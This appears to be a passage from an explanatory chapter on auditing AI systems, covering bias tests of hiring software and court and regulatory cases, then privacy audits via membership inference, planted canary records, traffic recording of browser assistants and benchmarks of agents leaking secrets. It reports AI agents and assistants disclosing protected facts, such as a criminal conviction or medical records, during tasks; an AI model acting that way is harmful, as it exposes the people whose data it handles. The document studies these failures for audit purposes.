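Companies can now hand many of these choices to AI agents that build a model from raw data and a written request. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) gave two agents the same skin images and asked for software to detect skin cancer. Each agent ran seven times with each of four instructions, which ranged from no mention of fairness to a list of specific techniques.

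Results varied widely between runs, and more detailed instructions did not reliably make them fairer. When the request said only to be fair towards skin tones, none of the programs written by one agent, AIDE, used the skin-tone data. When the request listed techniques, all of AIDE's programs included steps to correct for skin tone, but on the darkest skin they were often little better than chance at telling cancer from harmless marks. Software written by human experts was more accurate and fairer, and the fairest version used a copy of the dataset from which researchers had removed duplicate and poor-quality images. The agents used OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, so current agents may do better.

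## Auditing for bias

People can rarely tell from a system's design alone how it will treat different groups, so they have to test it. An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated standard, done by its maker or an outsider. Suppose a company uses software to decide which job applicants a recruiter will see. Auditors can test that software for bias in four main ways, and their choice depends mostly on how much access they have.

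| Design | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes by group | Real results, and applicants' race, sex or age | What caused a gap, and whether the software measures ability |
| Change one attribute | A way to run chosen inputs through the system | Bias through proxies that the auditor did not change |
| Test from outside with invented accounts | Believable accounts and many trials | Whether software or a person made the decision |
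| Inspect code, data and design records | The developer's cooperation or a court order | Effects that appear only in use |

### Comparing outcomes by group

Most published audits of hiring software compare how often it recommends people from each group:

1. Count the applicants in each group and the number the software recommends.
2. Divide the second number by the first to get each group's selection rate.
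3. Divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio.
4. Check whether chance could explain the difference.

If the software recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 / 30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. With 100 male and 100 female applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven, but with 1,000 of each it almost never would.

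The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). The rule can also be lenient. Selection rates of 90% and 72% meet it, with a ratio of exactly 0.80, even though the software rejects people in the second group nearly three times as often.

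A low ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, when it ruled against a power company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black than white workers and had no proven connection with the jobs. Under the law Congress passed in 1991, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

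### How pooling hides a disparity

Auditors also have to decide which applicants to count together. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes the researcher Sarah Bana on a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
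|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 (highest rate) |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 900 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 0.90 |

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity even if no job favours Black applicants. Suppose the software recommends 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 15% and 20% for finance jobs, so the Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate for both. If 80% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for finance jobs, the overall selection rates are 51% and 50%, and Black applicants appear to do slightly better.

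#### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a hidden disparity of this kind in real data. The Stanford-led study covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by pymetrics, which sells hiring software. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and the researchers believe employers usually rejected the rest without human review.

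Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Those rates easily pass the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' researchers also pooled the applications and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

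| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra applications recommended if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The true number of affected applications is probably higher, because only about 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers left out positions with too little data. But the study covers only one company's games up to 2022, so it cannot show how often today's résumé-screening software has the same problem. It also does not show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not tell how well the recommended applicants would have done the jobs. Dunham reports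 the first share as 26% of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.

Comparing groups can also miss harm to individuals. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. Rejection rates vary between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies.

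Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant at many companies. Repeated rejection would still be reasonable for someone unsuited to all ten jobs.

### Changing one attribute

An auditor who can run applications through the software can test individual decisions, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. The auditor scores an application, changes one attribute, such as the applicant's age, and scores it again. Repeating this with many applications shows whether the difference is consistent.

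If changing only the birth year on an application from 1968 to 1990 raises its score from 62 to 68, and the threshold is 65, age has changed the decision. This gives a rejected applicant much more direct evidence than a group ratio. The auditor also has to judge what else to change. Someone born in 1990 could not have graduated in 1991, but changing the graduation year as well may change how much experience the applicant seems to have.

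In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) uses counterfactual tests to choose which decisions a person should review. On public data about income and reoffending, rather than hiring, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed because of their protected attributes, compared with 6% when decisions were chosen by group membership. But Barach counts a decision as biased only if changing those attributes would reverse it, so these figures do not show that the method can find other kinds of unfairness. The method also misses any proxy that the auditor has not listed.

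The pymetrics models could easily have passed a test that changes an applicant's name or race and checks whether the score changes. They scored applicants' game results, which contain neither, so the score would have stayed the same. Researchers found the disparity only when they compared the results of real applicants.

#### Testing AI agents with invented characters

Researchers use a similar design on language models that act for people. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on everyday decisions, from lunch orders to job interviews. For each group they compared, a language model invented 20 characters with names, backgrounds and preferences. GPT-5.4 then played each character and chose between two reasonable actions in the same situation.

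The researchers tried 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender or political views and found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 scenarios with a choice between formal and informal channels, such as an online form and a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

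Some of the 506 cases are probably due to chance, because the researchers could rewrite and retest a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to as much as 19%. At that rate, about 150 of the 804 combinations would be false alarms, so most of the 506 cases are probably real. But they do not show how common bias is in everyday use, because the researchers were searching for it. The characters also differed in more than their group, so some of the stereotyping may have come from the model that generated them.

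Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. The participants made 8,010 comparisons in total, ranking the job interview first and a case about bedtime reading last. Their explanations show a weakness in relying on public judgement. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected to the stereotype, but another thought the behaviour was realistic.

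### Testing from outside with invented accounts

Auditors can often test a system without the company's help. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, quoted in Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), describes AI audits as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system". On a job site, auditors can create accounts for two fictional job seekers who differ only in gender, run the same searches from both, and compare the vacancies they see. The researchers who tested Facebook's job ads acted as advertisers rather than job seekers.

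Auditors can also send invented applications to employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers who sent 83,000 of them found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The researchers saw only which applicants employers contacted, so they could not tell whether software or a recruiter had turned down the others.

Creating fake accounts usually breaks a website's terms of use. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to create fictional job seekers would not commit a crime under the main American anti-hacking law merely by breaking those terms, but a site can still delete the accounts. New accounts also lack the years of clicks and searches that may affect what a real job seeker sees, so auditors can miss bias that develops over time.

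### Inspecting code, data and design records

An auditor with access to a company's records can identify decisions that an outside tester could only infer. For pymetrics, the most useful record might be the list of current employees whose game results trained each model, since clients influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. Records can also show which alternatives the developers tested and rejected, but they may not show how recruiters use the scores. Some pymetrics clients divided the recommended applicants into further tiers, which could create disparities that the vendor's own tests would not reveal.

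Companies have good reasons to keep such records private, such as protecting applicants' privacy and trade secrets. They may also worry about giving evidence to people who want to sue them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep the results confidential. An applicant may therefore need a court order to see a company's most informative audit.

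### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

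The audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 must be independent and report impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, therefore uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit".

Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

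The published audits also have serious weaknesses:

- **Pooled data.** An employer can rely on an audit that combines many companies' results and includes few or none of its own. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation appears to merge different positions, which would hide the disparities they found.
- **Artificial data.** About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants, and some of the test scores came from a random number generator.
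- **Missing groups.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
- **The wrong threshold.** For tools that give scores, auditors report the share of each group above the median. Suppose 52% of white and 48% of Black applicants score above it, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 12% of white and 8% of Black applicants, the ratio that matters is 0.67.

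Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose the software selected 45 of the 100 applicants recorded as Black and 50% of white applicants. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and all rejected, the true ratio would be 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80 under this kind of worst-case assumption, and 28% under a milder one. As published, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80.

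The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its audit rules for hiring software up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city department responsible for enforcement had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department.

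The department has promised to improve its handling of complaints, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits, predicts stronger enforcement. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The law has made public some evidence that employers would otherwise have kept private, but a job seeker still learns very little from a clean audit about the position she is applying for.

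### Rules for auditors and standards for audits

Employers in New York choose their own auditors, who have an interest in keeping clients happy. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An auditor can also choose the data and groups that make a system look fair, which is known as fairness hacking.

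In *California creates independent AI auditors*, Belsky (2026) reported in October that AB 1405 and SB 813 were central to the state's effort to establish independent oversight of workplace AI. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct, while SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to assess AI systems. Registration would make it easier to identify a bad auditor, but it would not by itself stop employers from choosing the most lenient auditor.

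The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18283, a standard on measuring and managing bias in AI systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of recruitment software that follows a finished standard formally recognised by the European Commission is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The people who write the standard could therefore settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as which groups an auditor should compare. A shared method would make audits easier to compare than New York's are, but nobody can decide on technical grounds alone how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

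### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Audits of selection rates matter less if nobody enforces the law behind them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on testing hiring software for adverse impact. Critics of disparate impact argue that it pushes employers to select people by race to avoid lawsuits. An employer can end up doing that if it adjusts its results to reach a ratio of 0.80, though the law also lets it keep a test with unequal results if it can justify the test.

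The order does not change the statutes, and private citizens can still sue under them. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, arguing that presidents and federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also pointed out that state laws prohibit unjustified disparate impact.

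Illinois and Connecticut have gone further. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer's legal risk therefore now depends more on where it hires.

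### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use them and got none. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated against him.

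Judge Rita Lin's rulings so far concern whether and how the case can proceed. According to a summary by Midpage, she refused to dismiss it because she found it plausible that Workday's tools take part in hiring decisions and create discriminatory disparities. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, or collective. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar at this first stage is low and that courts examine the evidence much more closely later. Workday lost twice more in 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June it failed to remove claims under California law, and in July the judge refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

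More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break it up and to reject wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. It also argues that the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work differently for each customer. Mills says the hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members of the collective would have to sue one by one.

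Workday's last argument resembles the criticism of pooled audits. If each employer sets up the software differently, an average across employers may be a poor guide to any one of them. But few rejected applicants could afford to gather the data for a separate analysis of every job. The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting Workday's own tests. According to an order from the Northern District of California, they complained that they were still waiting for its bias-audit documents, but the court added that evidence strongly suggested their own lawyers had neglected to pursue such material for seven months.

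### Does an audit accept the developer's goal?

The hospital algorithm is a good test of Ragnedda and Ruiu's objection to audits that do not question the algorithm's target. Its automatic cut-off selected white patients at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. Under the four-fifths rule, the algorithm would therefore have looked biased against white patients, even though Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

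Hiring audits can miss the same problem. The pymetrics models favoured people whose game results resembled those of current employees. Suppose a sales manager has always hired people who enjoy taking risks, although careful people would have sold just as much. A model trained on her staff will favour more risk-takers. It may select men and women at equal rates, which gives a perfect impact ratio, while rejecting careful people of both sexes for no good reason.

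The objection is therefore largely right about Local Law 144, which requires auditors to report ratios but not to check whether the software measures anything useful. It is weaker against disparate-impact law as a whole. Once an applicant shows an unequal result, the employer must justify the practice, and a court can ask whether resembling current employees has much to do with doing the job well. The applicant can then propose a different target as a less discriminatory alternative.

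Auditors could check, before anyone sues, whether applicants with high scores later do better work. But employers have performance records only for the people they hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased too. Even with a perfect measure of performance, a company would still have to decide whether to look for people who will sell the most this year or people who will still be there in ten years. An auditor with access to the data can train a model for each goal and show the company which applicants would get an interview under one but not the other.

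## Auditing for privacy intrusion

Someone whose medical record ends up in a training set usually doesn't notice, whereas a rejected job applicant at least knows that she was rejected. Auditors therefore have to look for privacy intrusions themselves. They can search the data a developer collected, test the trained model, record what a product sends over the internet, or monitor what an AI agent tells other people.

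### Sampling a dataset

An auditor can estimate how much personal data a dataset contains by counting it in a random sample and scaling up. Hong and colleagues did this with 0.1% of CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion captions, too many for anyone to read.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how many items the auditor finds. A count of *n* rare items typically varies by about √*n* from one sample to another. For the audit's 168 résumés, √168 is about 13, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 143 to 193, which scales to 143,000 to 193,000 in the full collection. The published range, 136,000 to 200,000, is wider because the researchers were making several estimates and wanted all of them to hold at once. If they had found only four résumés, the standard interval would have been about 1,000 to 10,000.

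These intervals account only for sampling error. The detection software also mistook random digits for account numbers, so the auditors checked its detections by eye. This check could not catch what the software missed, including much of the text in other languages. Because of these misses, and because 21.4% of the image links in the sample no longer worked, the estimates are lower bounds.

Finding no private data in a sample does not prove that the whole collection is free of it. If a collection contained 3,000 scanned passports, a random 0.1% sample would miss all of them with probability 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%.

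### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Developers rarely let outsiders sample a commercial model's training data, so auditors may have to test the model itself. Membership inference uses the fact that models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than new text. The auditor gives the model a passage, computes a score from the probabilities it assigns to the words, and labels the passage as training data if the score is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training passages that the test labels as training data, and the false positive rate is the share of other passages that it labels that way.

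Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But averages of this kind can hide a serious leak. Suppose someone tests 10,000 patients' records, 1,000 of which a developer used to train a model:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 5% |
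| False positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy across the two groups | 60% | 52% |
| Training records identified | 600 | 50 |
| Other records wrongly counted as "in" | 3,600 | 9 |
| Share of "in" results that are correct | 14% | 85% |

Test A is more accurate on average, but six out of seven of its "in" results are wrong. Test B is barely better than chance on average, yet it reliably identifies 50 patients whose records were in the training data. If the developer trained the model only on people with HIV, the test reveals that those 50 patients have HIV. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate therefore measures the privacy risk better than average accuracy does.

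#### From error rates to ε

The same two rates can disprove a claim of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Let the result be that the test returns "in". Its probability is the true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the training data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Pure differential privacy therefore requires

TPR ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × FPR, so ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

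Test B gives ε ≥ ln(0.05 / 0.001) = ln(50), or about 3.9. Test A gives only ln(1.5), or about 0.4. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, only test B would show that the promise was false.

An auditor has to estimate both rates, and very low rates are hard to estimate. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the usual precaution of using a lower confidence bound for the true positive rate and an upper one for the false positive rate. Suppose an auditor trains a small model 1,000 times with a record and 1,000 times without it, and the test returns "in" for 50 of the models trained with the record and one of those trained without it. The 95% bounds are about 3.9% and 0.47%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least about 2.1.

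### Why early tests on language models misled

To test whether a membership test works, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, separates them by date, treating Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as new.

Old and new articles differ whether or not a model has trained on them. An article that mentions ChatGPT, for example, cannot date from 2016. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, report that a simple word-counting classifier with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%. The classifier did far better than the best membership test on the same benchmark, so a high score on that benchmark could come from recognising when an article was written rather than whether the model trained on it.

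Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle text before training, so the text used just before a given point in training should not differ systematically from the text used afterwards. The researchers tested a copy of the model saved at that point, using earlier text as "in" and later text as "out". The word counter now did no better than guessing, and none of six published membership tests did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. This method works only when the developer publishes the training data, its order and copies of the model saved partway through training.

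Detection was more successful in another benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched the two sets of texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, then tried 18 methods on models whose training data is public. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68. One method averaged 0.59 on text from the first stage of training but 0.78 on text from a later stage, mostly because the later stage included curated maths problems, which were much easier to detect. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, some AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

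A low false positive rate does not protect against this mistake. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the usual metrics measure only how well a test separates two sets of texts, whatever makes the sets differ.

#### Stronger attacks

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined whether the published tests were too weak. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to about a billion parameters so that they could compare models trained with each text to models trained without it. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, but it rose to 0.797 when they trained one model on the same data ten times.

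Of the 1,000 texts that the membership inference attack ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not in it. The other 713 were, but the researchers could not realistically make the model reproduce any of them. The easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference and extraction therefore measure different risks, and passing one test is little evidence that a model would pass the other.

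The risk can be greater when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as the company's customer records. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.826. It identified 19.8% of training records in one dataset at a false positive rate of 1%, and 2.6% in another at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Although the second percentage is small, it corresponds to an ε of at least ln(26), or about 3.3, before allowing for sampling error.

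### Planting test records

A developer can avoid mismatched texts by inventing records and adding a randomly chosen half, called canaries, to the training data. Because the choice is random, a reliable difference in scores between the two halves must come from training. In *Hubble* (2025), which used planted biographies, membership tests ranged from an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, to a perfect 1.0, depending on the test set. On a model trained without the biographies, a standard test scored between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected.

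In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write strange but readable emails, because unusual records leave a stronger trace. They planted 3,000 of these among real emails from the energy company Enron, fine-tuned a model on the mix, and held back another 3,000 for comparison. Since the planted emails were fake, the researchers could read and repeat them without exposing anyone. They also tested synthetic data, which some companies release instead of a model trained on private records. They trained a second model on the synthetic data and could still detect planted emails that had influenced that data.

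According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), early audits of differential privacy trained a model many times, while newer ones plant many records in a single training run. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) states that under pure differential privacy, an auditor who guesses whether a record was in the data has at most an *e*<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>) chance of being right. At ε = 1 that is 73%, so 900 correct guesses out of 1,000 would disprove a claimed ε of 1.

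A low result may only mean that the auditor planted poorly designed records. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better-designed records raised the lower bound on ε to several times what earlier records had shown, although the training method was no less private. Planting records also requires access to the training process, so outsiders can seldom do it without the developer's help.

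### Recording what AI assistants send

A product can expose private information without training on it. AI browser assistants are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them, so they can read whatever the user has open. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited ten popular assistants for Google Chrome by passing a laptop's internet traffic through a proxy, a program that could decrypt and record everything the browser sent.

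The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites. Ten were public, such as Wikipedia and CNN, and ten were private or sensitive, such as a health portal, an email account and a tax site. They used their own accounts on the private or sensitive sites. On each site, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked it a follow-up question.

Several assistants sent whole pages, including medical records and students' grades, to their makers' servers. Merlin, which had about a million installations, also sent what users typed into forms, including a social security number on a tax site. It shared users' questions with Google Analytics, which tracks how people use websites. Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of the pages people visited to another analytics service, Mixpanel.

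Other designs exposed less data. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's server then tried to fetch the page, which it could not do for pages behind a login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. Because such alternatives exist, a developer who sends the whole page by default is putting convenience above privacy.

#### Testing for profiles

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They invented a user, a rich man in his thirties from southern California who loves horses, and revealed these facts through searches, browsing or page summaries. Then they asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich, and asked for three holiday activities to see whether the assistants would suggest riding. They repeated the questions in a new tab.

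After searches that revealed the facts, four assistants (Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google and an extension called Copilot) showed profiling on all five characteristics and suggested horse-related activities even in a new tab. The evidence from browsing is weaker. After the man had browsed relevant pages, Monica and Sider correctly answered "yes" to questions about his age and interests, but they gave the same answers in a control test that had revealed nothing about him, so they may have been guessing from the questions.

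Recorded traffic can prove that data left the browser, but not how long a company keeps the data or whom it passes the data to. It also doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, mainly binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover an extension that a patient installs herself, although the researchers call the collection of medical records a clear violation of it.

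### Giving agents secrets to keep

An AI agent may have a good reason to read a private document without having one to share its contents. Tests based on contextual integrity therefore give agents realistic tasks and check who receives which information. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), by Guo, Chen and colleagues, a recruiter asks an agent to email a manager about the progress of job candidates. The agent needs to read the candidates' files, one of which mentions a minor criminal conviction from 2017. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the conviction in the email.

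The benchmark has 936 such tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. All the people and records are invented. An agent leaks if it sends at least one protected fact to someone who should not receive it. The researchers ran each task five times.

| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak, first run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
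| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All of these agents completed at least 95% of the tasks, so the ones that leaked less did not do so by refusing to work. The software around the model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code. With Claude Code, it leaked in 32.5% of runs. If every run had carried that same independent chance of a leak, the agent would have leaked at least once in five runs on 86% of tasks. It actually did so on 46%, so it tended to leak on the same tasks each time.

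These leak rates do not represent everyday use. Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for complete notes in the source's own words. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent had leaked. They also did not give the tested agents the privacy rules.

#### Whose norms?

The rules came from seven American and European privacy laws, a fixed list of 39 kinds of sensitive information, and a language model. The model, GPT-5.4, played three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and a fact counted as protected only if all three objected to sharing it. This removes many borderline cases, but three characters played by one model are a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

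Human review of 50 tasks confirmed 94.3% of the labels marking information as protected. One disagreement was over telling hotel staff a guest's preferences, which could help them give better service. Personal preferences were also the most frequently leaked kind of information, at 84.7% on average, compared with 17.1% for credit card details. Many people may be happy to share some of the information counted as leaked.

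Other benchmarks use different norms. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) notes that some draw on laws and others on invented scenarios. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the test AgentDAM counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. *CI-Work* (2026), which covers office tasks, found violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents that passed on more of the information a task required also tended to leak more. Different results on two benchmarks may therefore reflect the benchmarks' rules and tasks as much as the agents' behaviour.

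### Reading policies and impact assessments

An auditor can also read a company's policies and disclosures. The review of six chatbot developers' policies found that chats were used for training by default and that some could be stored indefinitely. A recording of network traffic would not have revealed either practice. But a policy may be incomplete or false. Harpa stated on its Chrome store page that it did not collect or sell user data, although Vekaria and colleagues recorded it collecting health records and private messages. Merlin's disclosure labels in the store listed personal identifiers and location, but not the website content it was sending.

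Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation must describe the planned processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and set out the risks and safeguards. Hong and colleagues note that Oregon's privacy law also requires assessments for some high-risk uses, such as processing sensitive data.

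Developers can use an impact assessment to consider whether they should collect the data at all. Sampling CommonPool showed what it contained, but in a serious assessment its developers would have considered beforehand whether the project needed 12.8 billion images. However, an organisation assesses its own plans, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the result. The predictions in an assessment can also be wrong. If an organisation predicts that its assistant will not collect health data, an auditor should still test this by opening a medical record and monitoring the network traffic.

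### Why absence is harder to prove

An outsider can prove that an assistant leaks data with one recording of a social security number leaving the browser. Proving that it never leaks would require checking every page, every future update and everything that happens on the company's servers. If an agent had passed all 936 tasks in the benchmark, its true leak rate on similar tasks could still be about 0.3%.

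Membership tests have the same limitation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company trained a model on someone's record. If test B returns "in", the chance rises to 98%. If it returns "out", the chance falls only to 49%, because the test misses 95% of training records. A better test might detect some of the records that test B misses.

Differential privacy is the main exception, because its proof limits what any attack can reveal, including attacks not yet invented. If the proof shows that ε, the measure of privacy loss, is at most 8, and a test with planted records shows that it is at least 3, the true value lies between them. But the proof applies only if the company implemented the method correctly and used it on all the private data, and an outsider usually has to trust the company on both.
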